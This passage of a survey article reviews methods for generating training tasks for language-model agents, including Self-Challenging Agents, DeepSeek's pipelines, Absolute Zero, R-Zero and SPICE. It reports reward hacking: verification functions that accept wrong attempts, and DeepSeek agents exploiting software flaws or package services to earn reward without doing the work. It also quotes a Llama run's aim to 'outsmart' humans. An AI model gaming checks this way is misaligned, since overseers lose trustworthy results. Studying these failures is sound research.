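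A strong teacher and a very large amount of data could explain much of the result. Gudibande and colleagues found no benchmark gains from about 87,000 broad examples of ChatGPT's output, but they predicted that far more data might work. AgentInstruct generated about 250 times as many examples. The agents may have made that much data useful by keeping the tasks varied, but this is untested.

The process also required people to design the flows for each skill. Mitra and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the cost of running many agents and the difficulty of checking the data.

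### A challenger that explores before it writes

AgentInstruct could invent a library of functions and write tasks for it without anyone running them. This is risky when training an agent by reinforcement learning, because the agent needs tasks it can complete and a reliable way to score its attempts.

*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (2024) introduced a system for agents that use websites. One model proposes a task, such as buying a particular item. An agent attempts the task, and a judge decides whether it succeeded, which determines the reward. No person has to write tasks, but a proposed task may be impossible, and the judge may be wrong.

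Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, tried to fix both weaknesses. Their model acts as both a challenger, which explores an environment and proposes tasks, and an executor, which attempts the tasks and learns from its successes. The challenger receives no training, unlike in some later methods.

Each task has four parts, in a format that they call Code-as-Task:

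- an instruction in ordinary language
- a verification function, which inspects the final answer or the state of the environment and returns true or false
- an example solution, which should pass
- three failure cases, which are plausible but wrong attempts and should not pass.

Everything except the instruction is code, so a program can test whether the parts work together. It resets the environment to its original state, then checks that all the code runs and that the verification function accepts the example solution and rejects all three failure cases. If a check fails, the challenger receives the error message and can revise the task.

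### One retail task through the checks

One of the environments is a simulated online shop with a database of customers and orders and about 15 tools for reading or changing it. The challenger receives a customer's ID and looks up that customer's details and orders, so it doesn't have to invent order numbers, products or payment methods.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer named Olivia Nguyen wants to return a skateboard and receive the refund through PayPal. The verification function looks up her order. It tests whether the first item on the list of returns is the skateboard and whether the refund is going to her PayPal account. The following table runs this function on an example solution and three failure cases, which are illustrative, and on one further attempt:

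| Attempt | Correct? | Accepted by the function? |
|---|---|---|
| Example solution: return the skateboard, refund to PayPal | Yes | Yes |
| Failure case 1: return a helmet, refund to PayPal | No | No |
| Failure case 2: return the skateboard, refund to a gift card | No | No |
| Failure case 3: return a helmet, refund to a gift card | No | No |
| Another attempt: return the skateboard and a helmet, refund to PayPal | No | Yes |

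The task passes all the checks because the function gives the right result for the example solution and the three failure cases. But the function checks only the first item on the list, so a solver could return extra items and still earn the reward, as the last row shows. The filter would catch this only if the challenger had included such an attempt among its failure cases. Zhou and colleagues present this task as a high-quality example, though the sample task in their prompt avoids the same gap by also counting the items.

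After a retail task passes, the program removes the order number from the instruction, because a customer service agent should have to find the order in the customer's account. A language model then plays the customer. The solver talks to it and uses the shop's tools, and the verification function scores the result as 1 or 0.

### Learning only from successes

In the main experiments, the solver trained with the simplest form of reinforcement learning. For task c with verification function R_c, training minimises

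$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{c} \mathbb{E}\left[R_c(s_T, a_T) \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid \text{history}_t)\right]$$

Here π is the solver, a_t is its action at step t, and s_T and a_T are the environment's final state and the solver's final action. A successful rollout has a reward of 1, so training makes all of its actions more likely. A failed rollout has a reward of 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The method therefore amounts to supervised fine-tuning on successful rollouts, known as rejection fine-tuning.

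This makes some errors in the verification function worse than others. An error that makes a task impossible only wastes computing time, but if the function accepts wrong attempts, the model trains on them as if they were correct.

### Results with and without a teacher

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and four environments from two existing benchmarks. In M³ToolEval's Calculation environment, the agent solves problems with tools such as a travel planner and a message decoder. In its Web Browsing environment, the agent finds information on a set of artificial web pages. In Tau-Bench's Retail and Airline environments, the agent serves simulated customers. The researchers generated 800 tasks and 15 rollouts per task, 12,000 in total, and trained a separate model for each environment.

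For comparison, PAE was adapted to the same environments. Its challenger received only the tool descriptions or the first web page and wrote nothing but instructions. The same Llama model also acted as the judge.

They tested two settings. In self-improvement, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the tasks, attempted them and played the customers during training, so the data was self-generated in the strict sense. In distillation, the 8B model still wrote the tasks, but Llama 3.1 70B provided the rollouts. The table shows the share of the benchmarks' own test tasks that each model completed on a single attempt:

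| Model | Calculation | Web Browsing | Retail | Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no further training | 20.3 | 16.2 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 12.0 |
| Self-improvement with PAE | 27.6 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| Self-improvement with Self-Challenging Agents | 31.8 | 44.9 | 13.0 | 4.2 | 23.5 |
| Distillation with PAE | 44.3 | 45.6 | 23.7 | 6.7 | 30.1 |
| Distillation with Self-Challenging Agents | 43.2 | 50.0 | 28.9 | 6.7 | 32.2 |
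| Llama 70B, no further training | 57.3 | 64.0 | 34.6 | 9.2 | 41.3 |

Self-improvement almost doubled the average success rate, from 12.0% to 23.5%, while PAE barely changed it. However, more than 60% of the average gain came from Web Browsing. The gain in the Airline environment, from 2.5% to 4.2%, is too small to mean much. Those percentages appear to correspond to 30 test tasks with four attempts each, so the gain would be two extra successes in 120 attempts.

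In distillation from a stronger teacher, Self-Challenging Agents beat PAE by only 2.1 points, compared with 10.6 points in self-improvement. The two settings used the rewards differently. In distillation, the student trained on all of the 70B model's rollouts, including the failures, so it didn't matter whether a judge or a verification function scored them. (Training on only the successful rollouts lowered the average from 32.2% to 27.8%, perhaps because the larger model's failures still contained useful reasoning.) In self-improvement, the reward determined what the model learned from. The small model was apparently too poor a judge for this, and running code was much more reliable.

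Better rewards are probably only part of the explanation. PAE's vague instructions may also have done more harm when a weak model had to attempt them. The experiment changed the exploration, the task format and the source of the reward at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Exploration seems to have mattered less in the Calculation environment, where the tool descriptions contain nearly all the relevant information. There, PAE improved the model by 7.3 points in self-improvement and did slightly better than the competing method in distillation. In the other three environments, the challenger has no information about which orders, flights or pages exist until it calls the tools.

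### What the filter removes and what it misses

The checks rejected nearly everything that the small model wrote. Zhou and colleagues measured this for retail tasks by adding the parts of the format one at a time. One of the researchers then read 50 rollouts for each version to see whether the reward matched what had actually happened:

| Parts of the task | Required to pass the filter | Share that passed | Main fault in the tasks that remained |
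|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only (PAE) | – | – | Ambiguous or impossible requests |
| Plus verification function | The function runs | 47.7% | Impossible requests |
| Plus example solution | The function accepts the solution | 9.5% | Functions that accept wrong attempts |
| Plus failure cases | The function also rejects all failure cases | 5.2% | Instructions with missing information |

The challenger makes about 19 proposals for every accepted task, a pass rate of 5.2%. On a machine with eight GPUs, generating the retail tasks took 32 hours, attempting them took 24, and training on the results took three.

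The audit distinguished two kinds of error. In a false negative, the solver scores 0 because the task is impossible or unclear, or because the verification function is wrong. In a false positive, the solver scores 1 without doing what the customer asked. Requiring an example solution greatly reduced false negatives but increased false positives. In one case, the customer wanted to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, but the verification function checked only that the order's status was "pending (item modified)", so exchanging any item would have earned the reward.

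Keeping only the tasks whose example solution passes the verification function can make the remaining tasks worse overall. Suppose 5% of verification functions accept almost anything, and the other 95% are strict, accepting the challenger's example solution only 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 tasks, all 50 with lenient functions pass, along with 95 of the 950 with strict ones, so the share of lenient functions rises from 5% to 34%. Requiring each function to reject failure cases corrects this, because a function that accepts almost anything would accept those cases and be filtered out.

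With the failure cases added, the audit found no false positives in a sample of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The skateboard task shows one way such errors could still occur. Tasks written by people have similar problems. About 40% of Tau-Bench's original airline tasks counted as successful if the agent did nothing, and the researchers removed them from their experiments.

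Many false negatives remained despite all the checks. One instruction asked to return a thermostat but gave no information about the customer, so the solver could not find the account. The example solution passed because its code already contained the order number. The checks compare pieces of code with one another, but none compares the code with the instruction, which is all the simulated customer sees. Running a program can't fix this, but letting a solver attempt the task and reading what went wrong might.

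The filter also removed much of the wide variation in difficulty among the 8B model's retail tasks, as measured by the length of the example solution. Tasks from the 70B model kept roughly their original spread. Frequent coding mistakes by the weaker model could explain this. If a model writes each step correctly 70% of the time, it gets a five-step solution right only about 17% of the time. The filter would then accept mostly short tasks, even though longer ones might teach the solver more.

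### More tasks, more attempts or better tasks

A developer with a fixed budget can generate more tasks or have the solver attempt each one more often. In the Calculation environment, Zhou and colleagues compared training sets of 200, 400 and 800 tasks, with different numbers of attempts (rollouts) per task. More rollouts always improved performance on the training tasks, but they steadily improved test performance only with 800 tasks. They made little difference to it with 400 tasks and slightly lowered it with 200. With too few tasks, the model seems to have learned those particular tasks instead of how to use the tools.

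The training algorithm also mattered. Rejection fine-tuning raised the Calculation score from 20.3% to 31.8%. Online reinforcement learning, in which the improving model keeps making new attempts, raised it to 43.2% on the same tasks. This matched distillation from the 70B model, although the distillation experiment used the simpler form of training. Online training was less stable, and the success rate with GRPO could suddenly fall to zero without careful tuning.

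The researchers also tested whether better tasks would help further. They wrote five sample tasks for each set of calculation tools and had Llama 8B write similar ones using detailed documentation. They kept tasks on which 25% to 50% of the model's 16 answers agreed, inspected them by hand and stopped at 800. A model trained on these did better than one trained on 800 tasks from the challenger. However, the researchers had modelled their samples on the test, so some of the advantage may have come from the tasks' similarity to the test rather than their quality.

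The skills did not transfer well between environments. A single model trained on tasks from all four environments averaged 23.0%, slightly below the 23.5% of the separate models. The researchers read the rollouts and found that the models had mostly learned rules specific to their environment, such as asking for a customer's email address before looking up an account. The method removed the need for human-written training tasks, but people still built the environments, tools and databases, and wrote sample tasks into the challenger's prompts.

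### Synthesised tasks in production models

Later in 2025, some developers automated the construction of environments as well. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives an unusually clear account in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes the training of a large open model. It advertises 85,000 prompts for agent training, and a breakdown shows how many of them were generated:

| Type of task | Number | Environment | Prompts |
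|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from existing sources |
| Solving problems with code | 5,908 | Real | Taken from existing sources |
| General agent tasks | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

About 64% of the prompts were generated, but only about 5% of the tasks had a generated environment too.

For search tasks, DeepSeek had one agent explore an obscure subject on the web and write a question with an answer. Several other agents, with different prompts or versions of the model, then tried to answer it, and a verification agent checked all the answers by searching. DeepSeek kept a question only if the stored answer was correct and all the other agents' answers were demonstrably wrong. Checking against outside sources made it possible to keep these difficult questions. Answer-Consistency would have discarded all of them, because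 it treats disagreement with the stored answer as a sign of error.

The general agent tasks required the most invention. For a category such as trip planning, an agent collects data from the internet, stores it in a database and writes tools for reading it. It then writes a simple task with a solution and a verification function, and revises the code until the solution passes. Next it makes the task harder over several rounds, adding tools if necessary. The solution may use only the tools and ordinary calculations, so it can't succeed by reading the database directly.

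One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip starting in Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The second day's budget depends on the hotel's price. For example, if the hotel costs at least 800 yuan, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions takes a long search, but a program can check a finished plan almost instantly.

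Finally, DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. This removes tasks that are impossible for the model, but it would not remove a task whose verification function accepts wrong answers, and the description of the process doesn't mention failure cases like those in Code-as-Task. A test on 50 sampled tasks suggests that very lenient functions were uncommon, because an earlier DeepSeek model solved only 12% on the first attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62% on the first attempt and 82% within four, so most of the tasks were difficult but possible.

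DeepSeek also tested the generated environments on their own. Reinforcement learning on the general agent tasks alone substantially improved an early version of the model on three tests of tool use, in environments it had not seen in training. Reinforcement learning on search and code tasks did not. This is better evidence of transfer than the four-environment experiment. One possible reason for the difference is variety, since a model can't do well across 1,827 environments by learning the rules of just one. But DeepSeek's model was also far larger, so the comparison can't show that variety was the cause.

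Other developers report similar methods with less evidence about their effect. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), about Alibaba's model for long research tasks, describes an automatic pipeline that supplies data for every stage of training without human annotation. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes two pipelines that simulate tool use. One produced 161,608 single-task examples, averaging about 8,000 tokens each. The other generates longer conversations with a simulated user. The model scored 60 points on Tau²-Bench, a successor to Tau-Bench, after training on simulated data alone, without dedicated reinforcement learning.

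By late 2026, developers could start with only the name of a field. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a pipeline that takes a name such as "flight booking" and builds a working environment with verified tasks. In another of its pipelines, language models simulate both the tools and the user. A simulated tool may behave differently from a real one, so an agent can learn habits that work only in the simulation. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports getting more tasks by altering environments that have already passed verification, for example by introducing faults for the agent to repair.

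DeepSeek makes the strongest claim for this kind of data in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It used established training algorithms and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage to better generated data and environments. The report supports this with curves that rise as training continues, but it doesn't compare the new tasks with older ones under the same training. DeepSeek also based many of the tasks on records of employees and outside partners using its models, including cases where the models had failed, so the tasks were not purely synthetic.

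For coding tasks, DeepSeek divided the work among agents that design a task, build its environment, attempt it, inspect the attempts and repair any faults. It also trained the model to construct better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness. The inspecting agents look for ways to earn the reward without doing the work. DeepSeek frequently saw agents try this during reinforcement learning, sometimes by exploiting recently disclosed software flaws or by obtaining answers through the services that supply software packages. A check that is good enough to filter tasks may therefore fail once a capable model has thousands of attempts to get around it.

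## 2025–2026: Challengers trained against a solver

In Self-Challenging Agents, the challenger wrote tasks but did not learn from the results. From 2025, several research groups trained the challenger as well. It receives a reward for each task based on how often the solver succeeds, and reinforcement learning trains it to write more of the kinds of task that earn high rewards. As the solver improves, familiar tasks become too easy to earn much reward, which pushes the challenger towards harder ones.

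### Asymmetric self-play

The idea of training a challenger against a solver comes from earlier work on agents in simulated environments. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), an agent called Alice sets a task and another called Bob tries to do it. According to *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024), Alice takes a series of actions, and the state at the end becomes Bob's goal. Bob starts where Alice started and earns a reward for reaching that state. Alice earns a reward when Bob fails, and sometimes receives a penalty for goals that are too complex.

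Because Alice has already reached the goal, Bob's task is possible. But when a language model writes a mathematics problem, the problem may have no solution, or the stored answer may be wrong. Researchers have therefore tried several sources for the answers.

### Absolute Zero: answers from running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model write and solve puzzles about short Python programs. Suppose a program doubles a number and adds one. There are three ways to turn it into a puzzle:

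| Task type | What the solver sees | What the solver must find |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 3 | The output, 7 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 7 | An input that gives 7 |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also works for other inputs |

A Python interpreter computes each puzzle's output. For deduction and abduction, the challenger writes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program on that input twice. A filter rejects the puzzle if the program fails, uses a banned package or gives two different outputs. Training began with one example, a function that returns its input unchanged. From then on, the prompts for these two task types included some of the challenger's earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different.

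The solver attempts each puzzle several times. If a share s of the attempts succeed, the challenger's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is highest when exactly one attempt succeeds, although Zhao and colleagues write that it favours tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once earns 0.875 and a puzzle solved four times earns 0.5.

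They trained several models and averaged their scores on tests of programming and mathematics:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although every training task was about code. The 7B Coder model's score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics and from 56.6 to 61.6 in programming.

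That model also beat the best earlier 7B model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems, by 1.8 points. But the earlier model started from a different base, the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B. From that base, Absolute Zero reached only 46.8, compared with 48.6 for the model trained on curated problems. The Llama run also produced some worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

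### R-Zero: answers by majority vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, extended the approach to mathematics problems in ordinary language, which an interpreter can't check. The challenger and solver start as two copies of the same model and take turns training. In each iteration:

1. The challenger trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed.
2. The challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
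3. The most common answer becomes the label. A program keeps the question if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. The solver trains on these questions with GRPO for 15 steps.

If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the challenger's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The challenger also loses reward for repetition. A program groups similarly worded questions and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward of every question in it. If 32 of 128 questions form one group, each loses 0.25.

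The weakness is that p measures agreement, and the most common answer may be wrong. For the question about six-bead bracelets, five of the eight answers were 14 and three were 13, the correct answer. This makes p 0.625, so the challenger earns 0.75, and the solver then earns a reward for answering 14.

The researchers compared R-Zero with a version in which the challenger received no training. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests:

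| Starting model | Before | Untrained challenger | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

The 4B model's average score on three tests of general reasoning also rose, from 26.3 to 31.2. In one set of experiments, the full method scored 49.1 in mathematics. Removing the repetition penalty, which encourages variety, lowered the score to 45.8, and removing the difficulty filter lowered it to 47.4.

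### SPICE: answers from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave the challenger information that the solver lacks. A single model plays both roles. As the challenger, it reads part of a document and writes a question with an answer based on the text, which it then tries to answer as the solver, seeing only the question. *SPICE* used 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects.

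One document gave the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the challenger generated a question about the Moon's diameter, with an answer it could copy from the text. Later, it generated a question about the distance from a fictional planet to its star, given that the planet's moon exactly covers the star during an eclipse. Answering that requires a calculation with ratios, but the result is close to the Earth-Sun distance in the document, about 150 million kilometres.

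The challenger's reward depends on the variance of the solver's results. When a share s of the answers is correct, the variance is s(1 − s), and the reward for a valid question is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(s(1-s) - 0.25)^2}{2 \times 0.01}\right)$$

If one answer in eight is correct, the variance is 0.109 and the exponent is about −0.99, so the reward is 0.37. An invalid question gets a reward of −0.1.

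The following table compares the three rewards. For R-Zero, it assumes that the most common answer is correct and leaves out the repetition penalty.

| Solver's success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Absolute Zero therefore favours puzzles the solver can only just manage, whereas R-Zero and SPICE favour questions it gets right half the time. GRPO's advantages are also largest on average at that success rate. Liu and colleagues tested each reward within SPICE on Qwen3-4B-Base. The overall score was 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with SPICE's own.

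The SPICE reward does not account for lucky guesses, however. Some questions are multiple choice with four options, so a solver that guesses will be right about a quarter of the time. Two correct answers out of eight give the challenger a reward of 0.82, even if both were guesses. Mixing in questions without options reduces this problem, and the mixture scored higher (44.9) than multiple choice alone (42.0).

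The researchers also ran the competing methods themselves and tested all the models on 11 benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32B challenger | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

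SPICE scored highest each time, even against a much larger challenger that did not adapt to the solver. In a separate comparison on the 4B model, removing the documents lowered the score from 43.9 to 40.7.

### How much does training the challenger add?

The evidence is mixed on how much training the challenger helps. It added 4.9 points to R-Zero's mathematics score on the 4B model but only 1.6 on the 8B model. In Absolute Zero, rewarding only the solver lowered the overall score from 46.8 to 45.4, though the challenger still changed in that version because it shared its weights with the solver. Removing the earlier puzzles from the challenger's prompt caused a larger drop, to 43.8.

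Selecting tasks carefully may work about as well as training the challenger. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) kept the challenger's weights fixed. The challenger writes tasks and variations on them, the method scores each task from the solver's results, and a selection rule uses the scores to refine the training set. The trained solver was competitive with R-Zero's after less than half the training time.

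### How training breaks down

With R-Zero, a 4B model's performance rose for three iterations and then fell sharply. A 0.6B model's performance peaked after the first iteration.

Wrong labels are an obvious suspect. Huang and colleagues used Google's Gemini to check the labels, both for the normal method and for a version in which one model played both roles:

| Iteration | Score, two models | Correct labels | Score, one model | Correct labels |
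|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

A separate check using GPT-4o on 200 questions from each of the first three iterations put label accuracy at 79%, 69% and 63%. The two checks gave different accuracies, and neither model is a perfect reference, but both checks show a steady decline. R-Zero's reward makes this decline likely, because the challenger is rewarded most for questions that divide the solver's answers, where a majority vote is least reliable.

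But label errors can't be the whole explanation, because the 0.6B model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving with 49%. The researchers suspect that training only on generated data also reduces variety or strengthens the model's existing biases. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's challenger stagnates early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes collapse to challengers that drift towards trivial or unsolvable tasks.

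The best controlled test comes from Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on puzzles like Absolute Zero's deduction tasks. They varied whether a filter removed programs that failed or gave inconsistent outputs, and whether the rewards used the interpreter's true output or only the model's own answers. The untrained model solved about 14% of the test puzzles.

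| Source of the rewards | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The interpreter's output | 71% | 0.2% |
| The model's own answers | 67% | 0.7% |

The filter mattered far more than the reward. Without the filter, the challenger wrote programs whose output could change between runs, so even the interpreter's output was not a reliable answer. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own answers, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time. All 16 answers then earned the maximum reward, and because GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group, it could not correct the mistake.

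The damage can be hard to notice at first. When the filter let through 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed. When it let through 40%, test accuracy fell to 0.4%.

A strict filter prevented collapse, but late in training less than 1% of the challenger's proposals qualified for the training set, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the older puzzles. R-Zero's questions are harder to filter this way because no program can run an ordinary mathematics question to check whether it makes sense.

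### Self-Guided Self-Play: problems with a purpose

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied how a challenger rewarded only for difficulty can make problems complicated without making them useful. In their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, the challenger writes each new problem to help the solver with a particular problem it has not yet solved.

They used 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write such proofs, provided the starting weights for the challenger, the solver and a judge called the Guide. In each round:

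1. The challenger writes a simpler, related theorem for each target that the solver has not yet proved.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new theorem from 0 to 1 for relevance to its target and clarity.
4. The solver trains on the correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts, and the challenger trains on its rewards.

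The challenger's reward, before scaling within the batch, is the product of two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

R_solve is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, as in Absolute Zero, but it falls to zero if no attempt succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. It is 0.875 when one attempt in eight succeeds, 0.5 when half succeed (unless the theorem is among the easiest), and 0 when all succeed. Multiplying by the Guide's score can change which theorem gets the higher reward. For example, a convoluted theorem that the solver proves once in eight attempts gets 0.175 if the Guide's score is 0.2, while a clear, relevant theorem that it proves half the time gets 0.45 if the Guide's score is 0.9.

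Without the Guide, the challenger began to write long conclusions that joined several claims with "or", such as "n² + n is even, or n³ − 7n + 1 is prime, or …" (an illustrative example). A proof needs to establish only one of the claims, so the others add clutter and the solver learns little from them. The share of such theorems rose above 80% of the challenger's output, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the targets' average length. The solver had more problems to train on but proved fewer targets.

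The researchers fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far and estimated where it would level off. They estimated 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is small, since the estimates varied by about 1.1%, but the full method was ahead throughout training. Its estimated limit was 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

The link to unsolved targets mattered more than the Guide. Without either, the method did no better than reinforcement learning on the targets alone. A fixed challenger that still received the targets did better than this baseline, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the challenger wrote. Training the challenger had a clearer benefit in a run this long than it had in Absolute Zero.

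After 200 rounds, the 7B solver had proved more of the targets than a 671B version of the same prover did with four attempts per target. The comparison favours the small model, which had trained on the targets throughout and had made 6.3 million attempts by the time it overtook the large one, or about 1,900 per target counting attempts at the generated theorems. The result shows that a small model can keep making progress on a fixed set of hard problems, but not that it became the better prover in general.

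People still had a substantial role. Bailey and colleagues read the generated theorems during a long test run and rewrote the Guide's instructions whenever they found a new kind of flaw. The Guide also needed brief fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini's outputs to format its scores correctly.

### How long the gains last

Most methods have a much shorter useful life. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds and sampled eight solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems:

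| Round | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

By round 15, the model could no longer solve many problems even with eight tries, and it found fewer ways to solve the rest. Performance under the other five methods in the study also rose, levelled off and declined.

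The researchers propose a warning signal that needs no test answers. After each round, they train a very small language model on that round's questions and solutions. They then measure how much harder it finds the next round's text to predict:

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

Here D_t is the data from round t, and ℓ̄ is the average negative log probability per token under the small model trained on D_{t−1}. If the average is 1.8 for the old data and 2.1 for the new data, C_t is 0.3. A value near zero means the new round mostly repeats the old one. Stopping when C_t stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds raised the six methods' average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a percentage point of the best checkpoints. This stopping rule preserves earlier gains but doesn't enable further learning. A high C_t could also come from nonsense, which is hard to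 predict.

Some newer systems keep improving for more iterations. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver so that the method can also handle open-ended tasks. The judge learns from pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. For example, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should be better than one written in one go. J-Zero was still improving after ten iterations, whereas R-Zero and *G-Zero* (2026), another method for open-ended tasks, declined after two. But J-Zero's judge started as an existing reward model, which gave the system outside information about quality.

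Models can also improve over several rounds using answers from an interpreter, though with diminishing returns. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trained three copies of a 4B model only on tasks the copies had written themselves. The test had 889 questions, and the original model had answered none of them correctly. Together, the copies gave 103 correct answers after the first generation, 172 after the second and 209 after the third, so the net gain fell from 103 to 69 and then to 37. In the third generation, the copies gained 103 correct answers but lost 66 they had previously got right.

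## 2026: An orchestrator that revises tasks until they are useful for training

R-Zero and SPICE improve a challenger by changing its weights, while *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) changes only its instructions. An orchestrator has the challenger write a task, tests the task on a small model and a large one, and asks for another until the results suggest that the small model could learn from the task.

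The Meta team uses the name Autodata for the general idea of an agent doing a data scientist's job, and calls the version it tested Agentic Self-Instruct. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on data from Agentic Self-Instruct outscored a model about a hundred times larger, not trained on that data, on a test of legal reasoning. It is less clear how much of that gain came from the repeated revision.

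### The roles and the loop

| Role | Model | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Kimi-K2.6 | Runs the loop and tells the challenger what went wrong |
| Challenger | Kimi-K2.6 | Writes the task and the means of scoring it |
| Weak solver | Qwen3.5-4B | Attempts the task, and later trains on the accepted ones |
| Strong solver | Qwen3.5-397B | Attempts the task to show that it is solvable |
| Judge | Kimi-K2.6 | Scores the attempts |

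Kimi-K2.6 comes from Moonshot. The weak solver trains with GRPO on its own attempts, never on the strong solver's answers, so the strong solver influences only which tasks are kept. The two solvers could be the same model, with the strong one given more computing time or extra information, but Kulikov and colleagues did not test this.

In the first experiment, the source material was computer science papers. For each paper:

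1. The challenger reads the paper and writes a short context, a question, a reference answer and a rubric of 10 to 15 weighted criteria.
2. A quality verifier (Kimi-K2.6 again) checks that the context doesn't give away the answer, that the question requires reasoning and that the rubric tests content instead of format.
3. The weak solver answers three times, seeing only the context and the question, and the judge scores each answer.
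4. If the weak solver's scores are low enough, the strong solver also answers three times.
5. If any check fails, the orchestrator lists the failed questions for the challenger, with the reason for each failure, and asks for a new one.

### One paper through the loop

Meta's *Autodata* page, which went online in April 2026, three months before the team's paper, shows six rounds of questions based on one computer science paper. The first five questions failed. The orchestrator accepted the sixth, on which the weak solver scored 48% and the strong solver 93%.

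The next table shows how such a run might go, using an invented source paper and invented scores. In the paper, a small "draft" model speeds up a large language model by proposing the next few words, which the large model then checks all at once.

| Round | Question | Weak | Strong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain why drafting makes the large model faster. | 74% | Not run | Too easy |
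| 2 | What share of drafted words did the large model accept in the translation test? | Not run | Not run | Fails the quality check, because it tests recall |
| 3 | How would the speed-up change if the two models ran on separate machines? | 31% | 38% | The strong solver struggles too |
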